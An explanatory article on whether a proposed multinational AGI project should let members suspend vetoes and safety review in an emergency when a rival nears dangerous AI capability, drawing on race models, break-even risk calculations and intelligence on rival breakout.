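# Suspending vetoes in a joint AGI project when a rival nears dangerous capability

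## What a joint AGI project is and why a rival puts its vetoes under pressure

A joint AGI project is a proposed undertaking in which several governments would jointly fund, own and oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The governments would vote on how to run it, and some members could veto the riskiest steps. Vetoes would delay the project, so if a rival (a state or company outside the project that is developing comparable AI) seems close to a dangerous capability, members will ask whether they can still accept the delay. Somebody will then propose a fast-track clause, a rule that lets the project act in a declared emergency without its normal votes, safety tests or waiting periods. No joint AGI project existed as of December 2026, so the dispute is about what a founding treaty should say.

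AGI has no agreed meaning. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines it in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) as a system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially every economically useful task a human can do. It must also do each task more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. A rival could become dangerous well before its AI met this demanding definition. A system that could do most of the work of AI research, but no manual work, could help to build its own successor, which could build the next one faster still. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. In one scenario that Forethought takes seriously, the efficiency of AI algorithms improves by five orders of magnitude within a year.

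A veto is the power of one member, or of a minority too large to outvote, to stop a decision. Breakout is a term from nuclear arms control for a state rushing to build a bomb before other governments can react. In AI, it means a rival reaching a dangerous capability before others can respond, and breakout time is how long that takes. Nobody can measure breakout time for AI with any confidence, but there are guesses about a related quantity, the leader's lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if the United States stopped development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With a lead of that size, a board that sends a model back for eight more weeks of testing uses up almost a third of it.

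### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought calls its plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global communications satellite network. The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that the chip supply chain depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would ban frontier training runs (the largest and most advanced ones) outside the project. The project would contract out AGI development to one or more companies.

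Countries get votes according to their equity. The United States holds 52%, and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. The plan reserves 10% for countries "in good standing" and lets non-founders buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies may buy equity but get no vote.

Most decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. The main proposal gives three examples of a major decision: what values and rules developers train the model to follow, whether to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who has them run it), and whether to deploy it. The draft treaty in the appendix has a longer list:

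- which company gets the development contract
- constraints on the document that sets out how the AI should behave
- when to deploy a model
- when to release its weights
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
- whether to keep out a would-be member that is willing to pay and to follow the rules
- whether a non-member is in good standing
- amendments to the treaty
- enforcement of the project's agreements

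The draft treaty also leaves out the second condition, requiring two thirds of the votes but no separate count of founders. The omission looks like an oversight in a document that Forethought describes as a work in progress, but it changes who holds a veto.

| Decision | What it takes | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More than half of the votes | The US alone |
| Major, in the main proposal | Two thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders | The US alone; any four other founders; countries with over a third of the votes |
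| Major, in the draft treaty | Two thirds of the votes | The US alone; countries with over a third of the votes |
| Decrypting the model weights | Six of the nine founders | Any four founders |

The United States can carry any ordinary decision by itself, and nobody can carry one against it, because all the other countries together have 48%. On major decisions, no single ally has a veto under the founders' count, but four allies together do. The four chip countries could block a deployment, and so could the four Five Eyes partners other than the United States. The draft treaty removes the founders' count, which makes the allies' position much weaker. All eight together have 15%, far short of the third needed to block a major decision, so they would need more than 18 further percentage points from countries that joined later.

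The allies' veto could be weaker still, because the main text doesn't specify how to count equity that carries no vote. Suppose that nobody has yet bought any of the 23% and that the good-standing countries, which are not members, do not vote. Only 67 points of equity then carry votes. If "two thirds" means two thirds of all equity, the United States needs practically every ally, since 52 and 15 make 67 and the threshold is 66.7, so nearly every founder has a veto. If it means two thirds of the votes that exist, the United States has 78% and needs no ally, and it keeps that power until other countries hold at least 26 points between them. A treaty would have to settle which reading applies before anyone argued about suspending vetoes in an emergency.

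Some of the checks are physical. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, all with kill switches that the leadership of every founding member can access. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key, so that decryption needs six of the nine. Forethought proposes both measures to guard against defection by the United States, for instance if it took full control of the data centres once AGI existed. If any founder can use the kill switch alone (Forethought says only that all would have access), the switch is a stronger veto than any in the voting rules. Unless a fast-track clause removed the switch as well as suspending votes, an ally that disbelieved the alarm could still turn the machines off.

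Under the draft treaty, a non-member stays in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model with more than 10^27 floating-point operations (a count of the arithmetic involved) without the project's permission, and has not made cyberattacks or taken other aggressive action against members. In return, it gets a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A country that loses its good standing loses these benefits, and members cut it out of AI-related trade. A breakout by a non-member state would very probably break the rule, but deciding that a country has lost its standing is itself a major decision, so it needs the same two-thirds majority as the others.

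Neither the main proposal nor the draft treaty contains an emergency procedure. They set no deadline for a vote, name no one who may declare an emergency, and include no shorter form of safety review. Forethought probably did not decide against having such a procedure. It expects to be wrong about most specifics, and its *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says that Forethought does not currently plan to take the research further. Speed did matter to the design, though. The design was meant to give allies real influence over a small number of decisions and leave the daily running to the United States, partly to avoid too much bureaucracy.

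The original Intelsat had a way to break deadlocks. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American share, which meant at least some European support. For some of the fourteen, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a launch for two months but could not stop it if those three sided with the United States. Nobody had to declare a threat to use the rule, because it took effect after a fixed time. Members seldom needed it, since they took most decisions unanimously, and the AGI version drops it.

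### Why the lead matters so much

A joint project with a long lead can accept the delays its vetoes cause. Forethought wants training runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, because being far ahead lets the project go slowly at the crucial points. It thinks pauses of only a few months each could be very valuable. Vetoes are one way to make sure these pauses happen.

When a rival closes the gap, the project loses the lead that gave it time to be cautious. The members have as much reason for caution as before, because they understand their own model no better, but delaying now risks letting the rival overtake them. Forethought lists falling behind competitors among the drawbacks of an international project compared with a purely American one, and a higher risk of racing or conflict with China among its drawbacks compared with a project led by the United Nations. The plan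 encourages China to join as a non-founding member, but if China declines, the project faces its most likely rival from the start.

### Two designs with different vetoes

Other proposals place the power to block elsewhere, or give it to no one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out frontier training runs together. Belfield thinks the American government would probably notify and consult its allies and then decide, rather than submit decisions to a vote or seek consensus. The allies' protection is that they can leave with their money, talent and place in the chip supply chain, so Washington would have to keep most of them broadly supportive.

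Such a partnership has no veto to suspend, so it can act quickly in an emergency. An ally's threat to leave restrains decisions that take months, because Washington has time to see what it would lose, but it has much less effect on a decision made over a weekend. An ally that leaves after the project has deployed an untested model or attacked a data centre has objected too late to prevent it.

Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that creating superintelligence with present methods threatens human extinction. They propose a halt instead of a joint project. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and that limit, and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. An Executive Council, with the United States and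 China as its initial members, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions. Neither government could outvote the other on a council of two, so each would in effect have a veto. The coalition would have no frontier model of its own to speed up, so an outside developer would instead put pressure on the two governments to agree in time to stop it. The plan provides for disrupting the development of superintelligence if needed.

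### How far governments had gone by late 2026

None of these three designs exists, even as a pilot. On the allied side, the closest project is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. VOA (2026) reports that officials from the United States, Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. The initiative grew quickly, and Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean also notes the criticism that it is non-binding, unfocused and missing important countries such as Canada.

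On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine of the participants signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The signatories call the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. One of the five proposed groups is on "SI security and resilience". The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains* explains that SI stands for "super intelligence", the American government's name for AI in general since an executive order by President Trump. The term does not imply a system cleverer than people. The declaration does not mention developing a model together, and it has no voting rules. Only five of the nine founders in the Intelsat for AGI plan signed it: the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Japan and South Korea. The National's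 *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists Germany and the Netherlands as Pax Silica members, but neither signed.

Washington and Beijing have agreed to less in writing. They held a first official dialogue on AI in September 2026, agreed to create a channel for reporting serious AI incidents (not yet working in mid-November), and later set a second round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Chinese-language news report. American Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained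 how anyone would monitor it. Three days before the meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. Trump also said during the trip that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. These agreements fall far short of a council on which each government could veto the other's AI policy.

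### Three powers that a clause might grant

"Emergency powers" can mean at least three things in a joint project, and people who favour one of them may be appalled by another.

The first is the power to speed up development, for example by adding chips, enlarging a training run, or ending a planned pause. Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States may already have most of this power. Starting or enlarging a training run is on neither list of major decisions, so 52% of the vote is enough. The main limit is a sentence in the draft treaty that requires development to follow a responsible scaling policy, which ties further progress to safety tests and safeguards. Two thirds of the votes must approve that policy.

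Shortening or skipping safety review is a separate power, and here the allies' votes do count, both through that policy and through the vote on deployment. The danger in this case comes from the project's own system, which would harm the members along with everyone else if it proved uncontrollable. A rival's progress may be an excellent reason to want a model sooner, but it is not evidence that the model is safe.

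The power to act against the rival could cover anything from cutting off trade to sabotage, cyberattack and bombing. The draft treaty applies the two-thirds rule to the loss of good standing, which is at the mild end of that range, but doesn't cover the rest. Forethought lists cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and even war among the threats that other countries could make against a solo American AGI project. A joint project could easily face the same threats from countries that see it as a rival.

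These powers also differ in whether a government can reverse them. It can switch off extra chips and lift sanctions, but it cannot recall released weights or undo an airstrike. If a clause grants all three powers on one declaration, evidence good enough for buying chips is also enough to authorise an attack, which is a bad arrangement for any member that doubts the evidence.

### Two errors and three situations

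An emergency rule can fail in two ways. The project can fail to act on a real threat because four founders want another round of tests while the rival finishes. Or it can suspend its checks over a false threat, and deploy a half-tested model or attack a foreign laboratory without cause. With evidence of a given quality, making one error rarer makes the other more common, so reducing both requires better evidence.

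In a hypothetical case, the project has a new model with ten weeks of safety tests still to run. The American representative tells the board that a rival, whose system does most of its own research, will overtake the project within three months. The evidence is private intelligence that one member holds and the others cannot check. The representative asks the board to deploy the new model at once for cyber defence and to authorise an operation against the rival's data centres.

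In a **real breakout**, the report about the rival is correct. Ten more weeks of tests would use up most of the time the project has to act, and a determined minority of allies can insist on all ten weeks.

In an **honest false alarm**, the analysts believe what they report but are mistaken. Perhaps they took a boastful internal memo at face value, or read a new power station as a sign of a training run, when the rival is actually two years behind. A penalty for lying would not have helped, but a second team with access to the raw material might have caught the mistake.

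In a **manufactured alarm**, a member reports a threat despite knowing that it has little or no evidence, because it wants what the clause would unlock. The member may be hawkish, meaning that it favours a stronger response to any given level of threat than the others do, and may exaggerate a small danger to get that response. Or it may care little about the rival and want to be rid of its partners' vetoes. The second motive is a particular concern under Intelsat for AGI, because the United States is the member most likely to hold secret evidence about a rival, and the kill switches and divided encryption key are there to restrain the United States. If it could trigger a fast-track clause on its own word, it could release itself from those restraints.

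## The argument for emergency authority, premise by premise

A government can favour a fast-track clause without believing any particular alarm about a rival. Its argument concerns what the founding treaty should allow for, and it has six premises:

1. A rival may come close to a dangerous capability while the project is running.
2. The rival's success would do very great harm.
3. The project's normal votes and reviews are too slow to respond.
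4. Acting faster would prevent the harm, or make it much less likely.
5. The added risk of an accident in the project itself is smaller than the harm prevented.
6. Authority written in advance is safer than rule-breaking improvised in a crisis.

Premises 1 to 5 together justify acting fast in some cases. Justifying a treaty clause also requires premise 6, because a government could accept the first five and still prefer to keep the power out of the treaty.

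### A close rival and a slow board

Premise 1, that a rival may get close, is hard to deny, since the leader may be only months ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, advises a hypothetical American government project to plan for the case in which China has reached AGI or is about to. Her model for the level of detail is the nuclear war plan that the United States kept from 1961 to 2003. She also supplies the best objection to the premise, which is that several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the atomic bomb's development less cautious than it should have been. The project even accepted a small risk of igniting the atmosphere. This objection doesn't refute the premise, but it suggests that members will sometimes believe a rival is close when none is. How well they can estimate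 the chance that a rival is close is a separate and hard question.

The claim that a rival's success would be very harmful covers two different fears. The rival might keep control of its AI and use it to dominate other countries, which Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it is essential to prevent. Or the rival might lose control of its AI, which would harm everyone, including the rival. The fear of domination depends on the winner gaining a decisive advantage, which is disputed. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the winner's advantage as a variable ranging from nothing to winner-takes-all, partly because the loser may share in the benefits. The fear of an accident doesn't depend on a decisive advantage, but it is an awkward reason to hurry, because a project that skips its own tests risks causing the same kind of accident.

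Whether voting is too slow depends on the project's lead over its rivals. If the project has the large lead that Forethought wants, delay does little harm and the emergency clause serves no purpose. Supporters can answer that the clause is meant for a time when the project has lost its lead, perhaps because somebody stole the model. That is a fair answer, but it is also a reason to spend more on security now.

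No joint AGI board exists, so nobody has measured how long its votes take. Governments can move information fast, though. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, that cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour in its first year. A treaty could likewise require delegates to vote within a day. That would fix slowness, but it would not help a government that expects to lose the vote, and some of those who call the board too slow will really mean that it might refuse. Only an override would deal with a refusal, and it needs a better justification than lack of time.

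Hastings-Woodhouse also makes it easier to stop than to continue. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, though longer halts would need more senior approval. Moving a model past a safety checkpoint would require a supermajority of the board. People usually justify emergency power by arguing that events move quickly and delay can be fatal. That argument supports her emergency stop at least as well as it supports an emergency acceleration.

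### Whether speed would help, and at what risk

A better model might help the members to defend their networks, or let them reach a dangerous capability before the rival does. But putting more computing power into research saves less time than one might expect. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer that puts half its computing power into research gets through this period in 18 months. With a quarter, it still takes only 22.1 months, partly because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Gan's formula gives 15.8 months for three quarters, so ordering 50% more computing power for research would save about two months. The inputs are illustrative, and Gan does not claim to have estimated them. Skipping a ten-week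 test saves the full ten weeks, so a board in a hurry will look for time savings in safety review first.

The premise that the added accident risk is smaller than the harm prevented is strongest when the rival is reckless. If somebody is going to build the system anyway, a careful project that hurries a little may be safer than a careless one that arrives first. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that racing shortens the time available for safety research at each level of capability. It also draws people and AI labour away from that research, so the project does less of it in total. Gan's baseline places three quarters of the danger in the last three of the 18 months, when a rival's approach is likely to look most urgent.

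In Gan's baseline, where racing developers face a 75% chance of catastrophe, saving one more month adds roughly two percentage points to that chance. If the starting risk were close to zero, the same rise in hazard would add about eight points. The added risk could be far larger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

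### The break-even calculation

A simple formula shows how the premises about harm, speed and accident fit together. Let *p* be the chance that the rival is truly near, *a* the chance that speeding up prevents the harm, and *L* the loss if the rival succeeds. Let *d* be the added chance that the project causes its own catastrophe, and *C* the cost of that catastrophe. Speeding up pays if

*p* × *a* × *L* > *d* × *C*.

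Suppose *a* = 0.5, *L* = 60 and *d* = 0.05, on a scale where the project's own catastrophe, *C*, counts as 100. The right-hand side is 5 and the left-hand side is 30*p*, so the break-even value of *p* is 5/30, or about 0.167. The project should wait if *p* = 0.15, where the expected benefit is 4.5, and speed up if *p* = 0.20, where it is 6. A member who wants the clause used only has to raise the board's estimate of *p* by five percentage points, and nobody can measure a rival's progress precisely enough for the others to notice.

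But an exaggeration of that size does little damage on average. If the true chance is 0.15, speeding up loses half a point on a 100-point scale. If the true chance is 0.02 and a member persuades the board that it is 0.20, the project takes on 5 points of risk for 0.6 points of benefit. Rules against misrepresentation should therefore target large fabrications more than small exaggerations, although small exaggerations are much easier to get away with.

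The threshold moves a great deal when the other inputs change:

| Assumption changed | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17 |
| The rival's success is as bad as the project's own catastrophe (*L* = 100) | 0.10 |
| Speeding up works one time in four (*a* = 0.25) | 0.33 |
| The added accident risk is 15% (*d* = 0.15) | 0.50 |
| The added accident risk is 30% (*d* = 0.30) | 1.00 |

The 15% in the table is Roussel and colleagues' estimate of the catastrophic risk from racing, which they draw from surveys of AI researchers. At that level, suspending vetoes breaks even if the board thinks a near rival is as likely as not. At 30%, it breaks even only if the board is certain. Arguing about whether to trust the intelligence can therefore distract a board from the more important question of how much danger the skipped tests would have caught.

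### Three omissions from the formula

The formula assumes that the rival won't react to what the members do. But a rival that learns of the speed-up may speed up too and drop some of its own precautions. If this adds another 0.05 to the chance of a catastrophe on the rival's side, and that catastrophe would be just as bad for the members, the expected harm from speeding up doubles to 10 and the break-even *p* rises to 0.33. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, fears that states might go further and launch pre-emptive strikes merely because they perceive that a rival is making progress.

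The formula misses that a short delay can be very valuable when the evidence is thin and the decision is irreversible, because a board that waits can still act later. Take *p* = 0.20, where acting at once has a net expected value of 1 point. Suppose that two more weeks would settle whether the rival is really near, but would cut the chance of success, *a*, from 0.5 to 0.4. The board would then act only in the one case in five where the alarm is true, and would gain 0.4 × 60 − 5 = 19 points. That averages 3.8 points across all cases, so waiting is better even though it makes success less likely. However, no second look will settle the matter completely, and if the delay cut *a* below about 0.17, the board should act at once.

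The formula also compares speeding up with doing nothing. The project might instead tighten security, cut off chips, share a tested defensive tool, or talk to the rival. Suppose one of these would prevent the harm three times in ten, with no added accident risk. Speeding up would then add accident risk for a gain in effectiveness of only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the break-even *p* would rise to about 0.42. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an American project that stops because of a catastrophic risk to tell China why, ideally with verifiable evidence of the danger, and to begin work on a treaty.

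### Racing to the precipice

Economists and philosophers have studied the rival's reaction more closely than any other part of the argument. Most of them start from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so greater safety always slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

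A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

If the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake only by setting its safety just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it stays behind. The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the most safety the leader can choose before the second team would gain by lowering its own safety to overtake. A leader with Δ = 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1) chooses a safety of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.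 If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety, which is the argument for a large lead in algebraic form.

The model has no vetoes because it treats each team as a single decision-maker, but one is easy to add. Suppose the leader's partners refuse to let safety fall below 0.8, with Δ = 0.3 and *e* = 1 as before. The second team now wins with a safety of just under 0.5. The rival has got there first, as the hawks feared, but the risk of disaster has fallen from 70% to about 50%. Members who think a rival victory is as bad as a disaster would call the veto a mistake, but those who could accept a rival victory would say the veto made the world safer. Two allies could agree on every fact about the rival and still disagree about suspending the veto, because they differ on premise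 2.

The best-known result concerns information. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everybody's. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Case | Nobody's | Own only | Everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, capability matters a lot (*e* = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
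| Half enmity, capability matters little (*e* = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in both rows. Teams that know they are nearly tied also know that a small cut in safety could decide the race, while a team without that knowledge has less reason to think its own cut will matter. But in the second row, publishing every team's capabilities is safer than letting each team know only its own. Armstrong and colleagues find this exception where both enmity and the importance of capability are low.

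An intelligence report can change a joint project's estimate of Δ, its lead over the rival. A report that the rival has almost caught up leads the project to take fewer safety precautions, whether or not the report is true. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams into joint projects to lower enmity, and they find that having fewer competitors usually makes the race safer. Founding the project may therefore make the race much safer, but the remaining rival is still outside it.

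### What later models change

Critics have questioned nearly every assumption in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. The model assumes that safety only slows a team down, but a commenter on the LessWrong forum's *ai arms race* page objects that systems must be safe in at least some respects to work in the real world. The model also assumes that a disaster hits every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead puts the risk on the unsafe developer alone. Loss of control over a very capable AI is closer to a shared disaster, while a botched deployment that cripples the project's own computers is closer to one that harms only the developer.

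Later work qualifies the information result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that when rivals' capabilities are revealed, states that discover they are far apart compete less, and states that discover they are close compete more. In a plain-language summary, Emery-Xu and colleagues add that public knowledge of capabilities can keep a state from starting a dangerous race because it wrongly believes it is behind. Better information would then help most in a false alarm and might make matters worse in a real breakout.

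In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that secrecy makes restraint harder. Their model has two firms that can change speed at any moment, whereas Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once. A disaster becomes possible when the leader's capability gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before the other responds, which makes cheating more profitable. Fudenberg and Koh study profit-seeking firms but think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

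In the cautious equilibrium of their model, the firm that is behind always races, while the leader runs to a chosen distance ahead of safety research and then pauses until either safety research or the rival catches up. Because the follower races even when restraint is holding, its rapid progress alone is poor evidence that restraint has broken down.

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team loses no more from a disaster than the prize it would have won. Roussel and colleagues allow the harm from losing control to exceed the value of winning. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and a state that races and wins faces a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the winner takes all and there is little technical uncertainty, their payoff function implies that a state level with a pausing rival does better to pause once the harm from losing control exceeds about 1.6 times the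 value of winning. If the rival is racing, this threshold rises to about 8.9. The results change if the state has a lead big enough to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice. It then does better to pause however great or small the harm if the rival pauses, and the threshold is only about 1.4 if the rival races.

These numbers support both sides of the dispute over the clause. A project with a large lead can safely keep its vetoes even against a racing rival, as the clause's opponents say. But a project that has lost its lead is strongly tempted to drop them, as the supporters say, and the temptation remains even when racing is likely to end badly for everyone. The model has only two players and one round, so it can't show whether a short delay would be better than a full pause.

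*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the follower isn't very capable, the follower won't use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. The project could watch such a rival without racing it. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' behaviour depended on the rival's behaviour, their position in the race and momentum from the first round. These findings came from exploratory analysis of a short, stylised game in which risk fell only on the person taking it, so they are weak evidence about how governments would behave.

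Gan's results suggest that the project is unlikely to make the world safe through its own caution alone. Three racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common rule would extend development to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. If only one developer adopts the slower pace, the others slow down partway and the industry gets only part of the benefit. An ally that vetoes a deployment therefore adds less safety than it may think. But the same figures show that the project could gain much more from an agreement with the rival than from beating it by a few weeks.

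### Whether to write the power down

Suppose that a real emergency could justify speeding up. The founders must still decide whether the treaty should say so.

The argument for an emergency clause is that people write better rules when they are calm than when they are frightened. The founders can decide in advance who declares an emergency, how soon the power lapses and which safeguards stay in force. Without a clause, a leader who believes the threat is real will break the treaty and decide alone what limits, if any, to keep. Young gives the example of a consortium that fixes its response in advance, with sanctions on a member beginning within 72 hours of verified non-compliance so that there is no time to wrangle. But those sanctions require auditors to confirm a violation, and an outside rival has not agreed to audits.

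AI companies have written such clauses for themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. She reads the clause as acknowledging that competition can undermine safety rules. The clause also gave Anthropic an emergency power and let the company judge for itself whether there was an emergency.

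Opponents of any clause reply that writing the power down makes people more likely to use it. Without a clause, a government that wants to escape its partners' vetoes has to break the treaty openly. It risks retaliation from the countries that supply its chips, and its engineers and officials might refuse to carry out an unlawful order. With a clause, it needs only a convincing story about *p*, and the same engineers and officials will probably obey. The clause could also do damage before anyone invokes it. Members might worry less about keeping their lead, and a rival might treat every declaration as the first step towards an attack.

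The usual argument for an emergency clause is that leaders who face a real threat will act anyway, so the only choice is between regulated and unregulated emergency action. This is partly true of the Intelsat for AGI plan. The United States could enlarge a training run on its own votes, and it could attack a foreign data centre with its own forces. But the divided encryption key and the kill switches, if they worked as planned, would still block some actions, however determined its leaders were. Where the founders can build physical checks of this kind, leaving out the clause would stop some emergency action, whether justified or not.

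With the numbers used earlier (*a* = 0.5, *L* = 60, *d* = 0.05 and *C* = 100), speeding up gains 30 − 5 = 25 points if the rival is truly near dangerous capability and loses 5 if it isn't. A clause is therefore worth having if it leads to fewer than five extra mistaken uses for each extra justified one. If the added accident risk, *d*, is 0.15 instead, the gain and the loss are both 15, and the clause is worth having only if it leads to fewer than one extra mistaken use for each extra justified one.

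The claim that leaders will act anyway changes this sum, but not as its supporters intend. If leaders would act in every real emergency with or without a clause, the clause adds no justified uses. Its benefit must come from making emergency action safer, for instance by keeping a shortened set of tests that an improvising leader would have dropped. If it cuts the added accident risk from 0.08 to 0.05, it saves 3 points per real emergency, or 15 points over five. Three extra false alarms would cancel that saving. On that view, the conditions in the clause matter more than the speed it allows, and a clause that only suspended the votes would be worse than none. Countries with emergency clauses in their constitutions have left a long record that can help estimate how many false alarms to expect.

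## How well a rival's progress can be known

A board needs an estimate of how likely a breakout is before it can use the break-even chance of about 17%. Nuclear analysts have produced such estimates for decades with mixed results, even though they had physical evidence that AI analysts mostly lack.

### Breakout time

In nuclear policy, breakout time is how long a country would need, after deciding to build a bomb, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium or plutonium for one. It excludes the time needed to turn that material into a weapon. For uranium, analysts divide the enrichment work required by the amount the country's centrifuges can do in a year. Starting from natural uranium, a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium takes roughly 5,000 units of enrichment work, so 5,000 simple centrifuges that each do one unit a year need about a year. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was based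 on this calculation. It limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock so that breakout would take at least a year, up from the two or three months that American officials had estimated. Inspectors could count the centrifuges and weigh the uranium, and the amount needed for a bomb doesn't change, because it depends on physics.

For AI, the equivalent calculation divides the computing work needed for a dangerous model by the work the rival's chips can do in a month. If the model needs 10^27 operations and the rival can do 10^26 a month, breakout takes ten months. But Scher and colleagues point out that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so the figure for the work needed is a guess. That figure also falls as developers find better algorithms. A method that cut it to a third would cut the breakout time to just over three months, even if the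 rival bought no more chips. Such a method can spread through a published paper, a theft, or an engineer changing jobs.

Capability can also rise in jumps. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that new abilities can surprise even a model's own developers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that in April 2026 two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing in 2023. Even a spy with full access to a rival's plans can't find out what its next model will be able to do if the rival's own engineers don't know.

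### What each kind of evidence can show

AI chips are the nearest equivalent of centrifuges, because frontier training takes thousands of them and few companies can make them. *Geopolitics of AI*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, includes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate where the world's AI chips are. But customs records miss smuggled chips, and a count of chips inside China misses those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

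Even a perfect count of a rival's chips would leave a large error in estimates of its progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times the computing power of the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but the measured lead is nearer seven. The think tank attributes most of the difference to distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the expected lead. An analyst who missed half of the rival's chips would therefore overstate the lead by about three months, and one who forgot about distillation would overstate it by about six.

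Power use and satellite images show that a data centre exists, how big it is and roughly how much electricity it draws. They don't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. Scher and colleagues think that telling these apart would at first probably require inspectors with continuing physical access to the chips. A rival in the middle of a breakout is unlikely to allow that access.

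Released models are much better evidence, because outsiders can test them instead of relying on developers, who tend to overstate their models' abilities. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and found it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI keeps some of its tests private so that developers can't train on the questions. But developers choose which models to release, and a government close to a decisive capability would have good reason to keep its model to itself.

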